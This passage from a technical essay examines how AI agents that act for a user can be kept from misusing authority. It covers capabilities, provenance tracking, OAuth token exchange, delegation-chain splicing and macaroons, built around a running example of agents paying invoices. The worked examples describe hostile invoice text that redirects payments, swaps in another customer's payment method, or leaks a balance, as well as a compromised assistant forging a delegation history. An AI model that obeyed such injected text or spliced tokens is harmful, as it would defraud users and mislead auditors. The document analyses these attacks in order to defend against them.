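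Miller and colleagues distinguish two properties of Hardy's remedy. The first, "no ambient authority", means that a program must select the authority it uses, and switching hats also provides this. The second, "no designation without authority", means that a reference to a resource always carries the authority to use it. The second property implies the first, because a program selects the authority when it uses the reference. They consider the confused deputy problem hopeless while authority is ambient, and easiest to avoid when designation and authority are inseparable.

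In Alice's case, the assistant would hold a capability to pay Birch Ltd up to €500 at a time from her account, and would send it with the order. The payments agent would use that capability for the transfer and its own for the fee. Carl's order would fail because he has no capability to pay from Alice's account.

The €480 transfer fails for a different reason. Alice's capability allows payments only to Birch Ltd. The hidden line names the stranger's own account, where he is entitled to receive money, so he could supply a valid capability for it even if accounts could be named only by capabilities. If Alice had given the assistant a capability to pay anyone, joining the name to the permission would not have protected her.

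On the web, a capability can be an address that contains an unguessable secret. Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!* contrasts this with the usual arrangement, in which a browser attaches the user's login cookies to every request to a site, whichever page prompted the request. A hostile page can therefore make the browser act on the user's account. If the request must also include a secret, the hostile page can't produce a valid request because it doesn't have the secret.

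Few builders can choose how their bank controls access. An operator could keep the bank's account-wide token in a small gateway program and let agents present narrow capabilities to the gateway. This would work for Alice, though anyone who broke into the gateway would have access to the whole account. Hardy warned that when systems added capabilities to traditional mechanisms, the combined disadvantages sometimes outweighed the benefits. He wanted capabilities to be the foundation, as in his later operating system KeyKOS. He had feared that storing capabilities would take up most of the space in KeyKOS, but the systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones with access lists.

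### Close's argument about three parties

In *ACLs Don't* (2009), an HP Laboratories report, Tyler Close argued that access control lists (ACLs) cannot produce correct decisions when more than two principals are involved, because information needed for the decision is lost as messages pass from one party to the next.

In an email to a web standards mailing list, Close (2009) worked through an example with three parties that need not trust one another. A photo site and a printing service both keep their files with the same storage service, which decides what to allow based on which site a request comes from.

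1. The photo site asks the printer for a new print job.
2. The printer creates a file at the storage service, gives the photo site permission to write to it, and replies with its address.
3. The photo site tells the storage service to copy photo 123 to that address.

Now suppose the printer is dishonest and replies with the address of photo 456, which belongs to the photo site. The photo site sends its copy request as before. Because the photo site may write to photo 456, the storage service accepts the request and overwrites one of the user's photos with another. Close concluded that when access depends on a request's origin, no site can safely send a request containing an identifier it received from a third party.

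Ian Hickson, who was arguing the other side, replied that the photo site had simply trusted hostile input. Close asked what check it should have made. In this example, the site could refuse any address that holds one of its own photos. But it may be able to write to many other files, including print jobs at rival printers, and it would need to know which of them this printer was entitled to name. Alan Karp, another advocate of capabilities, adds in *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (2026), a mailing-list thread started by Mark Miller, that a deputy often may not know what its requester has permission to access, and that in health care the law can forbid it from knowing.

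Close pointed out that when addresses contain secrets, the three parties exchange messages in exactly the same format and need no extra validation. The printer can name only files whose secrets it knows, and it doesn't know the secret for photo 456.

Requiring both parties to have permission would not fix the access lists. The printer has no right to read photo 123 until the photo site sends it, so the rule would also block the legitimate job. The storage service needs to identify who supplied each address in the request, but the sender's identity applies to the request as a whole. Inspecting the calls in progress does not help either. In a message quoted by van Kesteren (2009), Close noted that a browser distinguishes only between sites, so it treats small programs by different authors on the same page as one party. Text from several sources in one prompt raises the same difficulty.

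Close's argument is strongest against systems in which the resource receives only the immediate sender's identity, as with most access lists. Lampson and colleagues' compound principals, such as "the assistant for Alice", carry more information from one message to the next. But they describe the request as a whole, so the bank could learn that the assistant was acting for Alice but not that the account number came from an invoice.

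### Taking capabilities back and keeping them in

Miller and colleagues answered two standard objections to capabilities, that nobody can revoke them and that any holder can pass them to anyone else.

Nobody can take a capability away from its holder, but the giver can hand out a reference to a forwarding program instead of the resource itself. Alice would give the assistant a reference to a forwarder that passes payment orders to the bank, and keep a second reference that lets her shut the forwarder off. Once she does, the assistant's reference stops working, and so does any copy that the assistant has given to the payments agent. Redell described this method in 1974. The forwarder adds a step to each order, but KeyKOS and a later system called EROS reduced the delay by storing each forwarder's destination.

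The second objection often rests on an argument that Boebert published in 1984. He imagined a system with secret and ordinary levels, in which programs at the secret level may read ordinary files but must not write to them. A program at the ordinary level has a capability to write to an ordinary file, and it stores that capability in the file. A program at the secret level reads the file, picks up the capability, and uses it to copy secrets into the file.

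Miller and colleagues reply that this works only if programs can store capabilities wherever they can store data. Most capability systems keep capabilities separate from data, so a program may be able to read a file's data but not pick up capabilities from it. These systems also let a program send a capability only to a party it already holds a capability for. If the assistant holds no capability for an outside agent, it cannot pass Alice's payment capability to that agent.

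This reply applies poorly to AI agents. Miller and colleagues accept that Boebert's result is valid for any system that cannot distinguish transferring a capability from transferring data. A secret web address is text, so a model with one in its prompt can copy it into an email. To get the protection Miller and colleagues describe, a builder would have to keep the secrets in software outside the model and show the model only labels for them.

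Others doubted how much these replies settled. Stachowiak (2009), writing from Apple in the web standards discussion, objected that answering complaints about capabilities does not establish how people should design secure systems. In a later exchange on a cryptography mailing list, a critic accused Miller and colleagues of picking examples that capabilities handle well and access lists handle badly. Access lists do have an advantage for a bank, which can check one list to see who may use Alice's account. With capabilities, it would have to find out who holds them.

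### Attacks that capabilities miss

Although many people had claimed otherwise, capabilities do not prevent all confused deputy attacks. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) proved this in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, using what they believed was the first formal definition of what a program must do to be free of such attacks.

They work with a small programming language in which each memory location has an owner and each part of a program runs with the authority of some principal. The program E has a gap for the attacker's code, and E[c] is the program with code c in the gap. The attacker wants to change certain locations. E is free of confused deputy attacks if, for every code c that lets E[c] finish and every such location r, at least one of these conditions holds:

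- No adversary control: whatever other code c′ the attacker had put in the gap, r would have ended with the same value.
- Direct adversary write: some code c″, running alone with the attacker's own authority, could have put that value in r.

A confused-deputy attack on r requires that the attacker can influence the value of r but could not have written that value directly. Without any influence on r there is no attack, and an attacker who could write the same value directly would not need a deputy.

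Hardy's compiler fails both conditions under access control. When the attacker gives it the location of a protected file, the file's final contents depend on the attacker's source code, and the attacker could not have written those contents to the file directly. Capabilities stop this attack because the attacker's code cannot obtain a capability for the protected location to pass to the compiler.

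The simplest counterexample has two locations, r and r′. The attacker may write to r′ but not to r, and the deputy copies the contents of r′ into r. Any value the attacker writes to r′ therefore ends up in r, so the attacker controls r. A check on who may hold which capability does not detect this, because the deputy's own code has the capability for r and the attacker never names r. Rajani and colleagues compare the attack to one in which text from a web form reaches a protected database through a web server.

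In another counterexample, the deputy writes 41 to a protected location if a flag is true and 42 if it is false, and the attacker controls the flag. The attacker determines which of the deputy's two instructions runs, without supplying the location or the value written.

Alice's narrow capability still allows two attacks. If someone changes Birch Ltd's invoice from €420 to €499, the payments agent uses the right capability to pay the right company the wrong amount. If someone changes the invoice's status from "paid" to "overdue", the agent makes a payment that isn't due.

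Whether these are confused deputy attacks depends on the definition, though Alice loses the €79 either way. In the mailing-list thread, Karp defines a confused deputy as one that uses its permissions on a resource that someone else designated. Nobody else designated r, so by his definition the copying program is not confused. Miller and colleagues had claimed only that a common type of attack could not occur, in which a malicious party designates a resource it is not supposed to access. The proof therefore contradicts broad claims about capabilities more than careful ones.

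Rajani and colleagues also prove that capabilities do prevent every attack if the deputy never holds a capability for anything that the attacker wants to change but cannot write to. They add that this restriction makes their language useless for almost all practical purposes. The payments agent, for example, could not hold any capability for Alice's account. A contributor to *Confused deputy*, a thread among capability developers, similarly says that a deputy that designates things only by capabilities is provably safe, but concedes that many normal deputies cannot meet that condition. Most of those, the contributor says, are safe for reasons that this simple argument cannot prove.

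### Tracking where values came from

Rajani and colleagues propose tracking provenance, meaning which parties have influenced each value. The system labels each value with the least trusted source that influenced it. Before the deputy writes to a location, the system checks that neither the value nor the reference to the location comes from a source less trusted than the location's owner. In the copying example, the value from r′ carries the attacker's label, so the system blocks the write to r.

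This simpler version misses the flag's influence, because the numbers 41 and 42 are in the deputy's own code. Full tracking adds a label for the program's current position. When the program branches on a value that the attacker has influenced, everything inside the branch takes on the attacker's label, and the system blocks the write. Rajani and colleagues prove that full tracking prevents every attack covered by their definition, without restricting how people write programs. However, it has more run-time overhead and stops some harmless programs, including one that branches on a less trusted value when no attacker is present.

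Some outside influence is legitimate, though. A compiler's charge depends on the size of the customer's source file, so the customer has to be able to affect the billing record. Rajani and colleagues therefore let a programmer endorse part of a program, to declare that its use of outside input is intended, and they exclude that part from the definition. Alice's payment would need such an endorsement, because the amount she owes comes from the invoice. The proof would then not cover the payment step itself. A separate check would have to compare the amount with something the invoice's author does not control, such as Alice's original order.

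Language models also make the tracking harder, because any part of a prompt may affect any part of the output. A cautious system would have to apply the invoice's label to everything the assistant writes after reading it. The system would then block every payment, or the builder would have to endorse them all. Designs such as CaMeL therefore attach capabilities to data in ordinary code outside the model.

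### Several valid capabilities in one prompt

Hardy's remedy relies on the deputy using each capability for the purpose it came with. Miller and colleagues compare this to labelling every key on receipt. Someone who tries every key on the ring in a locked door can still become a confused deputy. In the compiler, the code maintains this labelling because the routine that writes statistics refers only to the statistics capability. In an agent that keeps its capabilities in its prompt, the label is a sentence such as "use this one for Alice's invoices", and a hostile invoice can include text that contradicts it.

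Suppose Carl also buys from Birch Ltd, and the payments agent handles both customers in one session. It holds a capability from each to pay Birch Ltd. Alice's invoice contains a claim that her payment method has expired and an instruction to use the other one on file. If the agent acts on this, it uses Carl's capability to pay Alice's €420 invoice with his money. The payment passes the bank's checks because the capability is genuine, the payee is correct and the amount is within the limit.

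*Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) identifies this as the case that the classical remedy leaves open. Capabilities deal with a single request, but a program carrying out many steps may hold authority from several unrelated sources at once. The paper uses C₀ for the authority a request starts with, which is a set of operation-resource pairs. If the program later uses a pair outside C₀ that it holds from another source, it is acting on authority that did not come from the request that caused the action. Carl's capability is outside C₀ for Alice's request, so software with a record of which request led to the payment could refuse it, provided that record did not depend on the model's account of what it was doing.

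A builder can also give the model fewer capabilities to mix up. Miller and colleagues point out that capability systems can give each running instance of a program its own authority, whereas access lists in practice group instances under one account. The operator could start a new payments agent for each request. The agent handling Alice's request would hold her capability and the one for the ledger, but not Carl's. Alternatively, ordinary code could hold all the capabilities and attach the one that arrived with the request, so that the model supplies only the amount.

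Even then, the model can misuse the one capability it is supposed to use. A bank transfer normally has room for a short message to the payee, and Birch Ltd's invoice could contain an instruction to put Alice's bank balance there. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a design that ties capabilities to purposes, includes a proof that if a destination is both authorised and visible to outsiders, a monitor that checks capabilities but ignores the content and quantity of what is sent cannot prevent a leak to it. The paper concludes that capabilities need to be combined with rules about which information may be released and with content monitoring.

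## Recording who acts for whom at each handoff

When the payments agent sends an order, the bank needs to know whose authority the agent is using, and anyone who investigates later will want to know how the order reached the bank. The token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) as RFC 8693, provides fields for recording this.

### The three tokens in an exchange

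To request a new token, a program sends the authorization server one or two existing tokens. The required subject token represents the party on whose behalf the program is making the request. The optional actor token represents the party that will act. The program can also specify where it intends to use the new token and what scope it wants. The server validates the tokens, applies its own policy and, if the request passes, returns the new token.

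Suppose the bank accepts tokens from the operator's authorization server. Alice's system then makes two exchanges. In the first, the assistant sends a token from Alice's login as the subject token and its own credential as the actor token. The server issues a token for use at the payments agent. A common format is the JSON Web Token (JWT), a list of named values, known as claims, usually with the issuer's signature. Without its dates and serial number, this one contains:

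```json
{
  "iss": "operator-server",
  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "payments-agent",
  "scope": "pay-birch",
  "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
}
```

Here "iss" is the issuer and "aud", short for audience, is the intended recipient. The subject, "sub", is the party for whom the agents act, and "act" identifies the actor, which at this point is the assistant. The scope is a label that the services must define themselves, and here it stands for payments to Birch Ltd of up to €500 each.

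The assistant sends this token to the payments agent with an order for €420. The bank should not accept the token, because its audience is the payments agent. The payments agent therefore makes the second exchange, with the token it has just received as the subject token and its own credential as the actor token. The server issues a token for the bank:

```json
{
  "iss": "operator-server",
  "sub": "alice",
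  "aud": "bank",
  "scope": "pay-birch",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payments-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
  }
}
```

The outer "act" identifies the current actor, and the one nested inside it identifies the agent that acted before it. Each further handoff would add a layer, with the earliest agent in the deepest. Alice remains the subject throughout.

An impersonation token for the same payment would lack this history:

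```json
{
  "iss": "operator-server",
  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "bank",
  "scope": "pay-birch"
}
```

A builder can end up with this second kind without choosing it. In the main worked example from Jones and colleagues, a front-end service exchanges a user's token for a new one to call a back-end service. The new token identifies the user but not the front-end service. Even if the request includes an actor token, the issued token may lack "act", because the standard lets the server's policy decide whether to include it. For the bank to see the agents' names, the operator has to configure the server to include them, and the bank has to refuse tokens that lack them.

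An "act" claim contains only information that identifies the actor, so it doesn't record when the assistant handed over the job, what authority the assistant held at the time or what the job was. The actor's name may also be ambiguous, because two authorization servers can each register a "payments-agent". Jones and colleagues note that identifying an actor may require the issuer's name as well as the actor's.

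### How far the bank may rely on earlier actors

Under the standard, a recipient such as the bank must consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor when deciding on access. Earlier actors, recorded in the nested layers, are "informational only". The bank can therefore have a rule that the payments agent may act for Alice, but it may not base its decision on whether the assistant placed the order. If that matters, the authorization server has to account for it during the exchange, by refusing the request or issuing a narrower token.

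Servers may build the history differently, which is a practical reason for caution. On the IETF's OAuth mailing list, an implementer named Binula described an agent that received a token and exchanged it again, perhaps to change the audience or narrow the scope. The agent then appeared twice in the nested "act" claims, as if it had handed the job to itself. Binula asked whether servers should keep such duplicates or merge them, which the standard does not address. A bank that used the number of layers to count the agents that had handled a payment could get the wrong answer.

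### Naming the next agent in advance

The "act" claim records a handoff after the server has accepted it. The standard has another claim, "may_act", for recording who is eligible to become the actor. The operator's server could add it to the token that the assistant sends to the payments agent:

```json
{
  "iss": "operator-server",
  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "payments-agent",
  "scope": "pay-birch",
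  "act": { "sub": "assistant" },
  "may_act": { "sub": "payments-agent" }
}
```

When an agent presents this token for exchange, the server can compare the agent's identity with "may_act" and refuse any agent other than the payments agent. This meets the requirement that a grant name the incoming agent, and the server can check it before the handoff takes effect.

Like "act", the "may_act" claim only identifies a party and cannot contain its own expiry date, so it does not limit the agent to one invoice or one afternoon. It can also support impersonation as well as delegation, so an agent named in the claim might receive a token that hides its involvement from the bank. The claim is optional, and the standard does not specify that a token without it is closed to further agents, so the operator has to decide what its absence means.

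### The chain-splicing argument

In February 2026, Chiradeep Chhaya sent the OAuth mailing list an argument that this record can be false even when every signature on it is valid. The attachment, *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, rates the problem as critical for systems that use the chain in access decisions or audits. The write-up has not been reviewed. According to its disclosure statement, Claude and Gemini helped with the analysis and provided "independent validation" from the text of the standard. The author line still contains a template placeholder. The write-up describes no trial against a working authorization server, but its reasoning can be checked against the standard.

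Suppose Carl, the operator's other customer, uses a reporting agent that draws up his accounts and has no business with Alice. An attacker has taken control of Alice's assistant. Adapted to this case, the attack has four steps:

1. The assistant holds a valid token with Alice as the subject and itself as the actor.
2. It obtains a credential that identifies the reporting agent. It may copy one from a log, or the reporting agent may cooperate by logging in and handing one over.
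3. It sends both to the authorization server, with Alice's token as the subject token and the reporting agent's credential as the actor token.
4. The server finds both valid and issues a new token.

The new token contains:

```json
{
  "iss": "operator-server",
  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "bank",
  "scope": "pay-birch",
  "act": {
    "sub": "reporting-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
  }
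}
```

The write-up calls this splicing, because pieces of two legitimate workflows form a chain that "never actually occurred". The bank receives a token genuinely signed by a server it trusts, and has no reason to reject it.

In this example, the server accepts two tokens that do not belong together, then adds the new "act" layer itself. The write-up eventually identifies accepting the mismatched tokens as the root cause, but its summary attributes the weakness to nested "act" claims having no signatures of their own. The attacker does not edit any claims, and an edit would invalidate the signature on the whole token. Separate signatures from the server would not fix the problem, because a server that accepts the wrong pair would sign the new layer too.

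One defence of the standard is that earlier actors are informational only. The write-up's reply is that people will use whatever appears in a log, for example to decide whom to blame or to confirm that a human took part. That is a fair point about audits, but a more direct reply is that the doubtful entry is the outer one, which identifies the reporting agent as acting for Alice and is the one recipients are supposed to rely on under the standard. The nested entry in the spliced token is accurate, since the assistant did hold Alice's token.

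However, the server can refuse the pair, because the standard lets it reject any token that its policy makes unacceptable. Jones and colleagues don't specify a rule for matching subject and actor tokens, so the standard permits the check described in the write-up but does not require it. A server that only validates signatures will not perform that check.

### A false history or an unapproved handoff

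Whether the spliced token contains a false history depends on how the assistant obtained the second credential.

If the reporting agent cooperated, it now has a token for Alice's account and can use it. The token accurately records that the assistant held the authority and passed it to the reporting agent, which now acts on it. But nobody allowed the assistant to bring in another agent or approved the reporting agent. A better record would describe this handoff more precisely, but wouldn't make it authorised.

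If the assistant copied the credential, it can use the new token itself, and the bank's log will record the payment as the reporting agent's even though that agent never took part. An investigator who believed the log would question the wrong agent.

The write-up does not separate these cases clearly, and some of its examples overstate what an attacker gains. In one, two companies, Acme and Globex, run agents on a shared platform. A splice puts Globex's analytics agent into Acme's chain, which lets it read Acme's data. But the attack needs Acme's token and a compromised agent in Acme's chain, and the compromised agent could read whatever the token allows and send it to Globex without the splice. The splice adds direct access for Globex's agent and a token that makes the access look approved.

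In another example from the write-up, the attacker gains something more serious. A build agent is allowed to deploy software to a test environment. A separate rollback agent can change the live system, but only through an incident process with extra approvals. Splicing makes it look as if an ordinary release led to the rollback agent, without those approvals. If the live system grants access based on the rollback agent's name, the attacker bypasses the incident process. The attack would fail if the live system also checked the scope and the server had not widened it during the exchange.

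A "may_act" claim would stop both versions of the attack on Alice, provided the server enforces it, because the reporting agent is not listed. But an attacker who copied the payments agent's credential would pass, because that agent is listed. According to the write-up, "may_act" shows that an agent is eligible, but not that its credential came from the same workflow. To stop an attacker with a copied credential, the server would need proof that whoever presents it holds the agent's key.

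### What the mailing list replied

Ayesha Dissanayaka, who was working on a draft about agents acting for users, agreed that the standard has a gap but objected to any fix that requires listing the whole chain of agents in advance. An agent may not know which others it needs until it is partway through a task, and a list of every possible actor would make tokens enormous. A fixed list would also prevent another trusted agent from stepping in after a failure.

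She suggested that the assistant return to the authorization server each time before involving another agent. The server would check whether it trusts that agent, or ask the user to approve a risky one, and then issue a token for that agent alone. At the next exchange, the audience of the subject token would have to match the identity in the actor token.

Chiradeep (2026) replied that the matching rule blocks the basic attack. If the audience of Alice's token is the assistant, the server will reject the token when the reporting agent's credential accompanies it. But the assistant could first ask for a new token with the reporting agent as its audience. If the server issues one without checking whether the assistant may delegate to that agent, the later match succeeds and the attack still works, but starts at an earlier step. Chiradeep therefore wanted to combine the matching rule with a policy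 check, through "may_act" or an equivalent.

The same message lists practical difficulties. An agent may run as dozens of copies, so a token for "payments-agent" has to match a credential for copy number 47. A token may have several audiences or none. In a chain that crosses organisations, one server cannot verify that another performed the check. Each handoff also requires a round trip to the server, so an outage there would stop every handoff. Alice's two exchanges per payment would take little time, but the delay would be noticeable for an agent that engages many others in quick succession.

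Jeff Lombardo, a security specialist at Amazon Web Services, argued in March that the authorization server should decide whether to accept an exchange based on the risk. He doubted that one rule could suit every system, because agents choose their route as they go and the server cannot predict it. He wanted agents to send more context about what they intended. He accepted that the edge cases called for better security guidance, but was not convinced that the standard needed more mandatory requirements.

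Chiradeep agreed about the complex cases and narrowed the request to "just name the attacks", so that implementers would at least consider them. Chiradeep asked for this believing that no mainstream authorization server validates the integrity of a delegation chain, but cited no survey. None of the three disputed that the server has to decide whether one agent may bring in another. They disagreed about how much the standard should prescribe, but whoever runs the server needs a policy either way.

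### The Entra actor-token flaw

The write-up cites a real example of such a failure, a flaw in Entra ID, Microsoft's service for managing organisations' user accounts. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-55241 in a public catalogue of security flaws. Each customer organisation has a separate area in Entra ID, called a tenant.

Lombardo examined the comparison and described two failures. Azure AD Graph, an interface to the account directory, accepted an actor token inside an outer JWT that had no signature, and it did not check that the actor token came from the tenant the request was trying to access. An attacker could therefore take an actor token from one tenant, edit the unsigned outer token on their own machine and try user identifiers until one matched a user in another organisation. The attacker could then act as that user, with administrator rights if the user was an administrator. Microsoft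 patched the flaw in July 2025.

The equivalent in Alice's system would be a payments agent that could type "alice" into the subject field itself and a bank that accepted the result without a signature. Lombardo concluded that enforcing the signature would have prevented the flaw, and that the flaw had nothing to do with how "act" or "may_act" relates to the subject. Chiradeep conceded that the connection to splicing was weaker than the write-up had presented it. Every token in a splice has a valid signature, so enforcing signatures would not help.

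The tenant check is a closer parallel. A credential that is valid in one organisation does not show that its holder may act in another, just as a valid credential for Carl's reporting agent does not show that the agent may act for Alice. In both cases, the software accepted an actor's credential without confirming that it was valid for the party named as the subject.

### The actor-chain draft

Several proposals would let later parties rely on the nested history. The most detailed, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), keeps the existing meanings of "sub", "act" and "may_act" and adds rules for building and checking the chain.

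An agent joins the chain only when it calls another agent or service. The assistant starts the chain by calling the payments agent. The payments agent joins when it exchanges the token to call the bank, not when it receives the order. The chain is then the assistant followed by the payments agent, and the bank would join only if it called another service. New actors go at the end, and nobody may insert one earlier or remove or reorder those already there. An agent that refreshes its own token does not appear again, which avoids one source of duplicates like those Binula described.

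This rule leaves out an agent that receives a token, does some work locally and calls no other agent. Such an agent can sign an optional acknowledgement that it accepted responsibility for the request, without joining the chain.

Each chain also has a random identifier, "acti", which the authorization server creates when the workflow starts and which stays the same throughout. Investigators can use it to gather the tokens for one payment even if the assistant engaged two other agents. It would not stop every splice, because the reporting agent's credential could come from an ordinary login outside any workflow and so have no "acti" to conflict with Alice's.

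The draft offers two levels of evidence. In a declared chain, the authorization server asserts the chain's history, and recipients have to trust the server. In a verified chain, each actor also signs a step proof with its own key. The signature covers the workflow identifier, the state of the chain so far, the actors the signer is permitted to see, and the intended recipient. A signature from one workflow therefore cannot be reused in another.

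The server then combines the proofs into a cumulative commitment, a digest that depends on every step so far. If H is the hash function that computes digests, and p₁ and p₂ are the step proofs of the assistant and the payments agent, a simplified version is:

- c₁ = H(p₁)
- c₂ = H(c₁, p₂)

If someone later replaced the assistant's proof with another, c₁ would change, and so would c₂. An auditor who has the proofs can recompute the digests and compare the last one with the one in the token. The commitment does not contain the proofs, so somebody has to keep them for as long as an investigation might need them.

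The table compares a signature from the incoming agent with a "may_act" claim that lists only the payments agent. It assumes that the server enforces whichever check is in use, and that a thief has copied an agent's credential but not its signing key.

| What the assistant does | Is the recorded history true? | Check against "may_act" | Signature from the incoming agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands over to the payments agent, as approved | Yes | Passes | Passes |
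| Hands over to the reporting agent, which cooperates | Yes | Fails | Passes |
| Uses a copied credential of the reporting agent | No | Fails | Fails |
| Uses a copied credential of the payments agent | No | Passes | Fails |

A signature shows that an agent took part, and "may_act" shows that somebody approved it in advance. An operator needs both to stop all three attacks.

Neither check would stop the €480 payment to the stranger, because the approved agents handled it and both would sign truthfully. In the draft, the signed description of the target always includes the token's intended recipient. It can also include a particular resource or request number, but need not include the payee or amount. Prasad and colleagues say their design does not cover the safety of a request's contents or the business rules for approving it.

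### The cost of showing the chain

A full history reveals which agents a person uses and in what order. Alice may not want her bank to know which company supplies her assistant, and a business may not want one contractor to learn about the others. Lombardo also pointed out that an audit trail discloses past interactions.

Prasad and colleagues therefore define three levels of disclosure for both declared and verified chains, which makes six profiles. A token can show the whole chain, a selection chosen by the authorization server, or only the current actor. The choice applies to the whole workflow, so changing it requires restarting with a new identifier. The server may also replace Alice's name with an alias, and it can keep a fuller history than the tokens show.

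How much of the chain the bank can see determines which rules it can apply. Under these profiles, unlike in the original standard, the visible chain is authoritative, so the bank could require orders to come through Alice's assistant, provided the assistant is visible. Prasad and colleagues use a bank's processing of wire payments as their example of showing only the current actor. With that setting, Alice's bank would see only the payments agent and would have to trust the authorization server about everything earlier in the chain.

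The basic design also cannot show the bank information, such as an earlier agent's name, while hiding it from the payments agent, because both can read the token. Prasad and colleagues leave recipient-specific encryption to later work. Even when names are hidden, "acti" stays the same at each step, so two recipients who compared their logs could tell that they had served the same workflow.

A chain may also cross into another organisation whose authorization server issues its own tokens. That server can replace Alice's name with a local identifier, such as a customer number. The commitment does not prove that the two refer to the same person, so the bank still has to trust that the servers matched them correctly.

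### The OAuth Actor Profile

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses a different problem. Many systems infer who is acting from the registration of the client, OAuth's term for the program that requests tokens. This fails when several agents share one registration. If the operator runs ten agents under the name "operator-payments", the bank cannot tell from that name which one sent the order. The draft distinguishes the registered client, the subject whose authority is in use, and the actor using that authority.

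Its main aim is to keep these identities in the same form as a request passes through different kinds of token. In its example, Alice asks an agent to book a business trip. The request goes from her employer's system to an outside booking service, and then to that service's internal tools. Each organisation issues its own token. Alice remains the subject, and the actor changes only when a new party explicitly takes over presenting the token. The draft also adds a label for the kind of party involved, such as a user, a service account or an AI agent, and a way for servers to advertise that they support the format.

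McGuinness directs recipients to base access decisions on the subject and the current actor together, which is close to the original standard. Prasad and colleagues focus more on the path between them. The core of McGuinness's profile has no signed history of earlier steps, but optional companion drafts add one. *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026) adds a signed receipt for each visible handoff, recording which issuer added the actor and which key the token was tied to at the time. Another companion draft at the IETF has each actor sign a record of its own participation and the target it authorised, much like a step proof.

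The choice of signer affects what the record can prove. An issuer's receipt shows that a server accepted the reporting agent as an actor for Alice, but a server that failed to detect a splice would also issue one. The actor's signature is harder to obtain without the agent's involvement, but it cannot prove that Alice wanted the agent involved. McGuinness leaves the decision about who may act for whom to each deployment.

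Both proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire after at most six months unless a new version replaces them. Unlike RFC 8693, they don't represent the consensus of the IETF. The 15 June 2026 version of the actor-chain draft is due to expire on 17 December. In April, Prasad and colleagues presented the work under the name of a different IETF group, SPICE. McGuinness's draft of 30 April is an individual submission and is due to expire on 1 November 2026. Anyone who builds on either draft should expect its field names and rules to change.

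An operator with a single authorization server can do much of this without waiting for the drafts. Because the server takes part in every exchange, it can keep a list of approved handoffs and check each request against it, as the splicing write-up also recommends. Signed steps are more useful when the bank or an auditor does not want to rely on the operator's server, or when the chain runs through several organisations and no single server handles every exchange.

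## Passing on less authority and ending it in time

An accurate record of who acted for Alice does not limit what they could do. In the token exchanges described above, the assistant and the payments agent both received the scope "pay-birch", which covers any number of payments to Birch Ltd of up to €500 each. Suppose the job is to pay invoice 73, for €120. The payments agent then needs authority for that one payment, and only until the bank has made it. Narrowing authority as it passes from one party to the next is called attenuation. Under this rule, a party must not pass on authority wider than its own in any respect.

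### Restrictions that a holder can add but not remove

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token whose authority the holder can reduce without contacting the issuer. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a signature. The signature is a short code that HMAC, a standard function, computes from a secret key and a message. Nobody can work out the key from the code.

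Suppose Alice's bank issues macaroons. It chooses an identifier n for her grant, keeps a secret root key K, and gives the assistant a macaroon with two caveats. The assistant adds two more before handing over the job. In simplified form, the signatures are:

- s₀ = HMAC(K, n)
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "payee = Birch Ltd")
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "amount ≤ €500")
- s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "invoice = 73")
- s₄ = HMAC(s₃, "amount ≤ €120")

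Each signature is the key for computing the next, and a macaroon contains only the latest one. The assistant received s₂ from the bank, which is all it needs to compute s₃ and s₄. It keeps s₂ and sends the payments agent the identifier, the four caveats and s₄.

To remove the €120 limit, the payments agent would need s₃, which it cannot recover from s₄. If it edits a caveat, the bank will notice, because the bank recomputes the whole chain from K and compares the result with the signature it received. The payments agent can use s₄ to add a caveat such as "amount ≤ €900", but the €120 limit would still apply, because an order must satisfy every caveat.

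The bank tests the caveats against each order, so they restrict only what the bank can observe. It can check the payee and the amount itself, but it relies on the payments agent to write the correct invoice number on the order. A misled agent could write "73" on a payment for something else, though the other caveats would still limit that payment to €120 and to Birch Ltd.

A caveat can also require evidence from another party, such as confirmation from a service where Alice approves invoices. The assistant would create a new key and put two encrypted copies in the caveat, one for the approval service and one for the bank. Once Alice approves, the service uses the key to sign a second macaroon, perhaps valid for only a minute, and the payments agent sends both macaroons to the bank. The bank recovers the key while recomputing the chain, so it can check the approval without any prior relationship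 with the approval service. This gives the bank evidence from the service itself, rather than only the assistant's report that Alice approved.

López-Alt (2013), in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials*, formally defined security for these tokens. According to Birgisson and colleagues, her proofs also established that such caveats must use encryption that detects tampering.

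### Narrowing a token offline or through a server

Only the bank can check Alice's macaroon, because checking it requires the root key, and anyone with that key could make a macaroon with no caveats. Birgisson and colleagues call this the main disadvantage of macaroons compared with public-key credentials. They also acknowledge that macaroons' only real advantages over the more expressive of those older systems are efficiency and ease of adoption. On their test server, an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds and an RSA signature, a common public-key type, took 458.

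Biscuit is an open-source token format that uses public-key signatures instead of the shared secret. A holder narrows the token by adding a block of restrictions, again without contacting the issuer. Any service with the issuer's public key can check the token but cannot create one. Birgisson and colleagues had outlined a public-key version of their design, in which each holder creates a new pair of keys when passing on authority. The holder certifies the new public key along with any added restrictions and gives the recipient the private key. The recipient can do the same for the next agent, but it cannot sign as the earlier holder, so it cannot undo that holder's restrictions.

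*AIP* (2026), which proposes an agent identity protocol built on Biscuit, rates Biscuit above the other existing formats. But Biscuit specifies only the token, so two companies that adopt it separately have no agreed way to identify each other's agents. The Eclipse Foundation hosts the Biscuit project and lists implementations in several programming languages, so a builder does not have to write the cryptography.

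In a token exchange, the authorization server narrows the authority and can also refuse the recipient. Attenuation by itself restricts how much authority a holder can pass on, but not who receives it. If the assistant sent the €120 macaroon to Carl's reporting agent, the bank would accept it from that agent.

| | Macaroon | Biscuit | Token exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can narrow it | Any holder | Any holder | The authorization server |
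| Who can check it | Whoever has the secret root key | Anyone with the public key | Anyone with the server's public key, if the token is a signed JWT |
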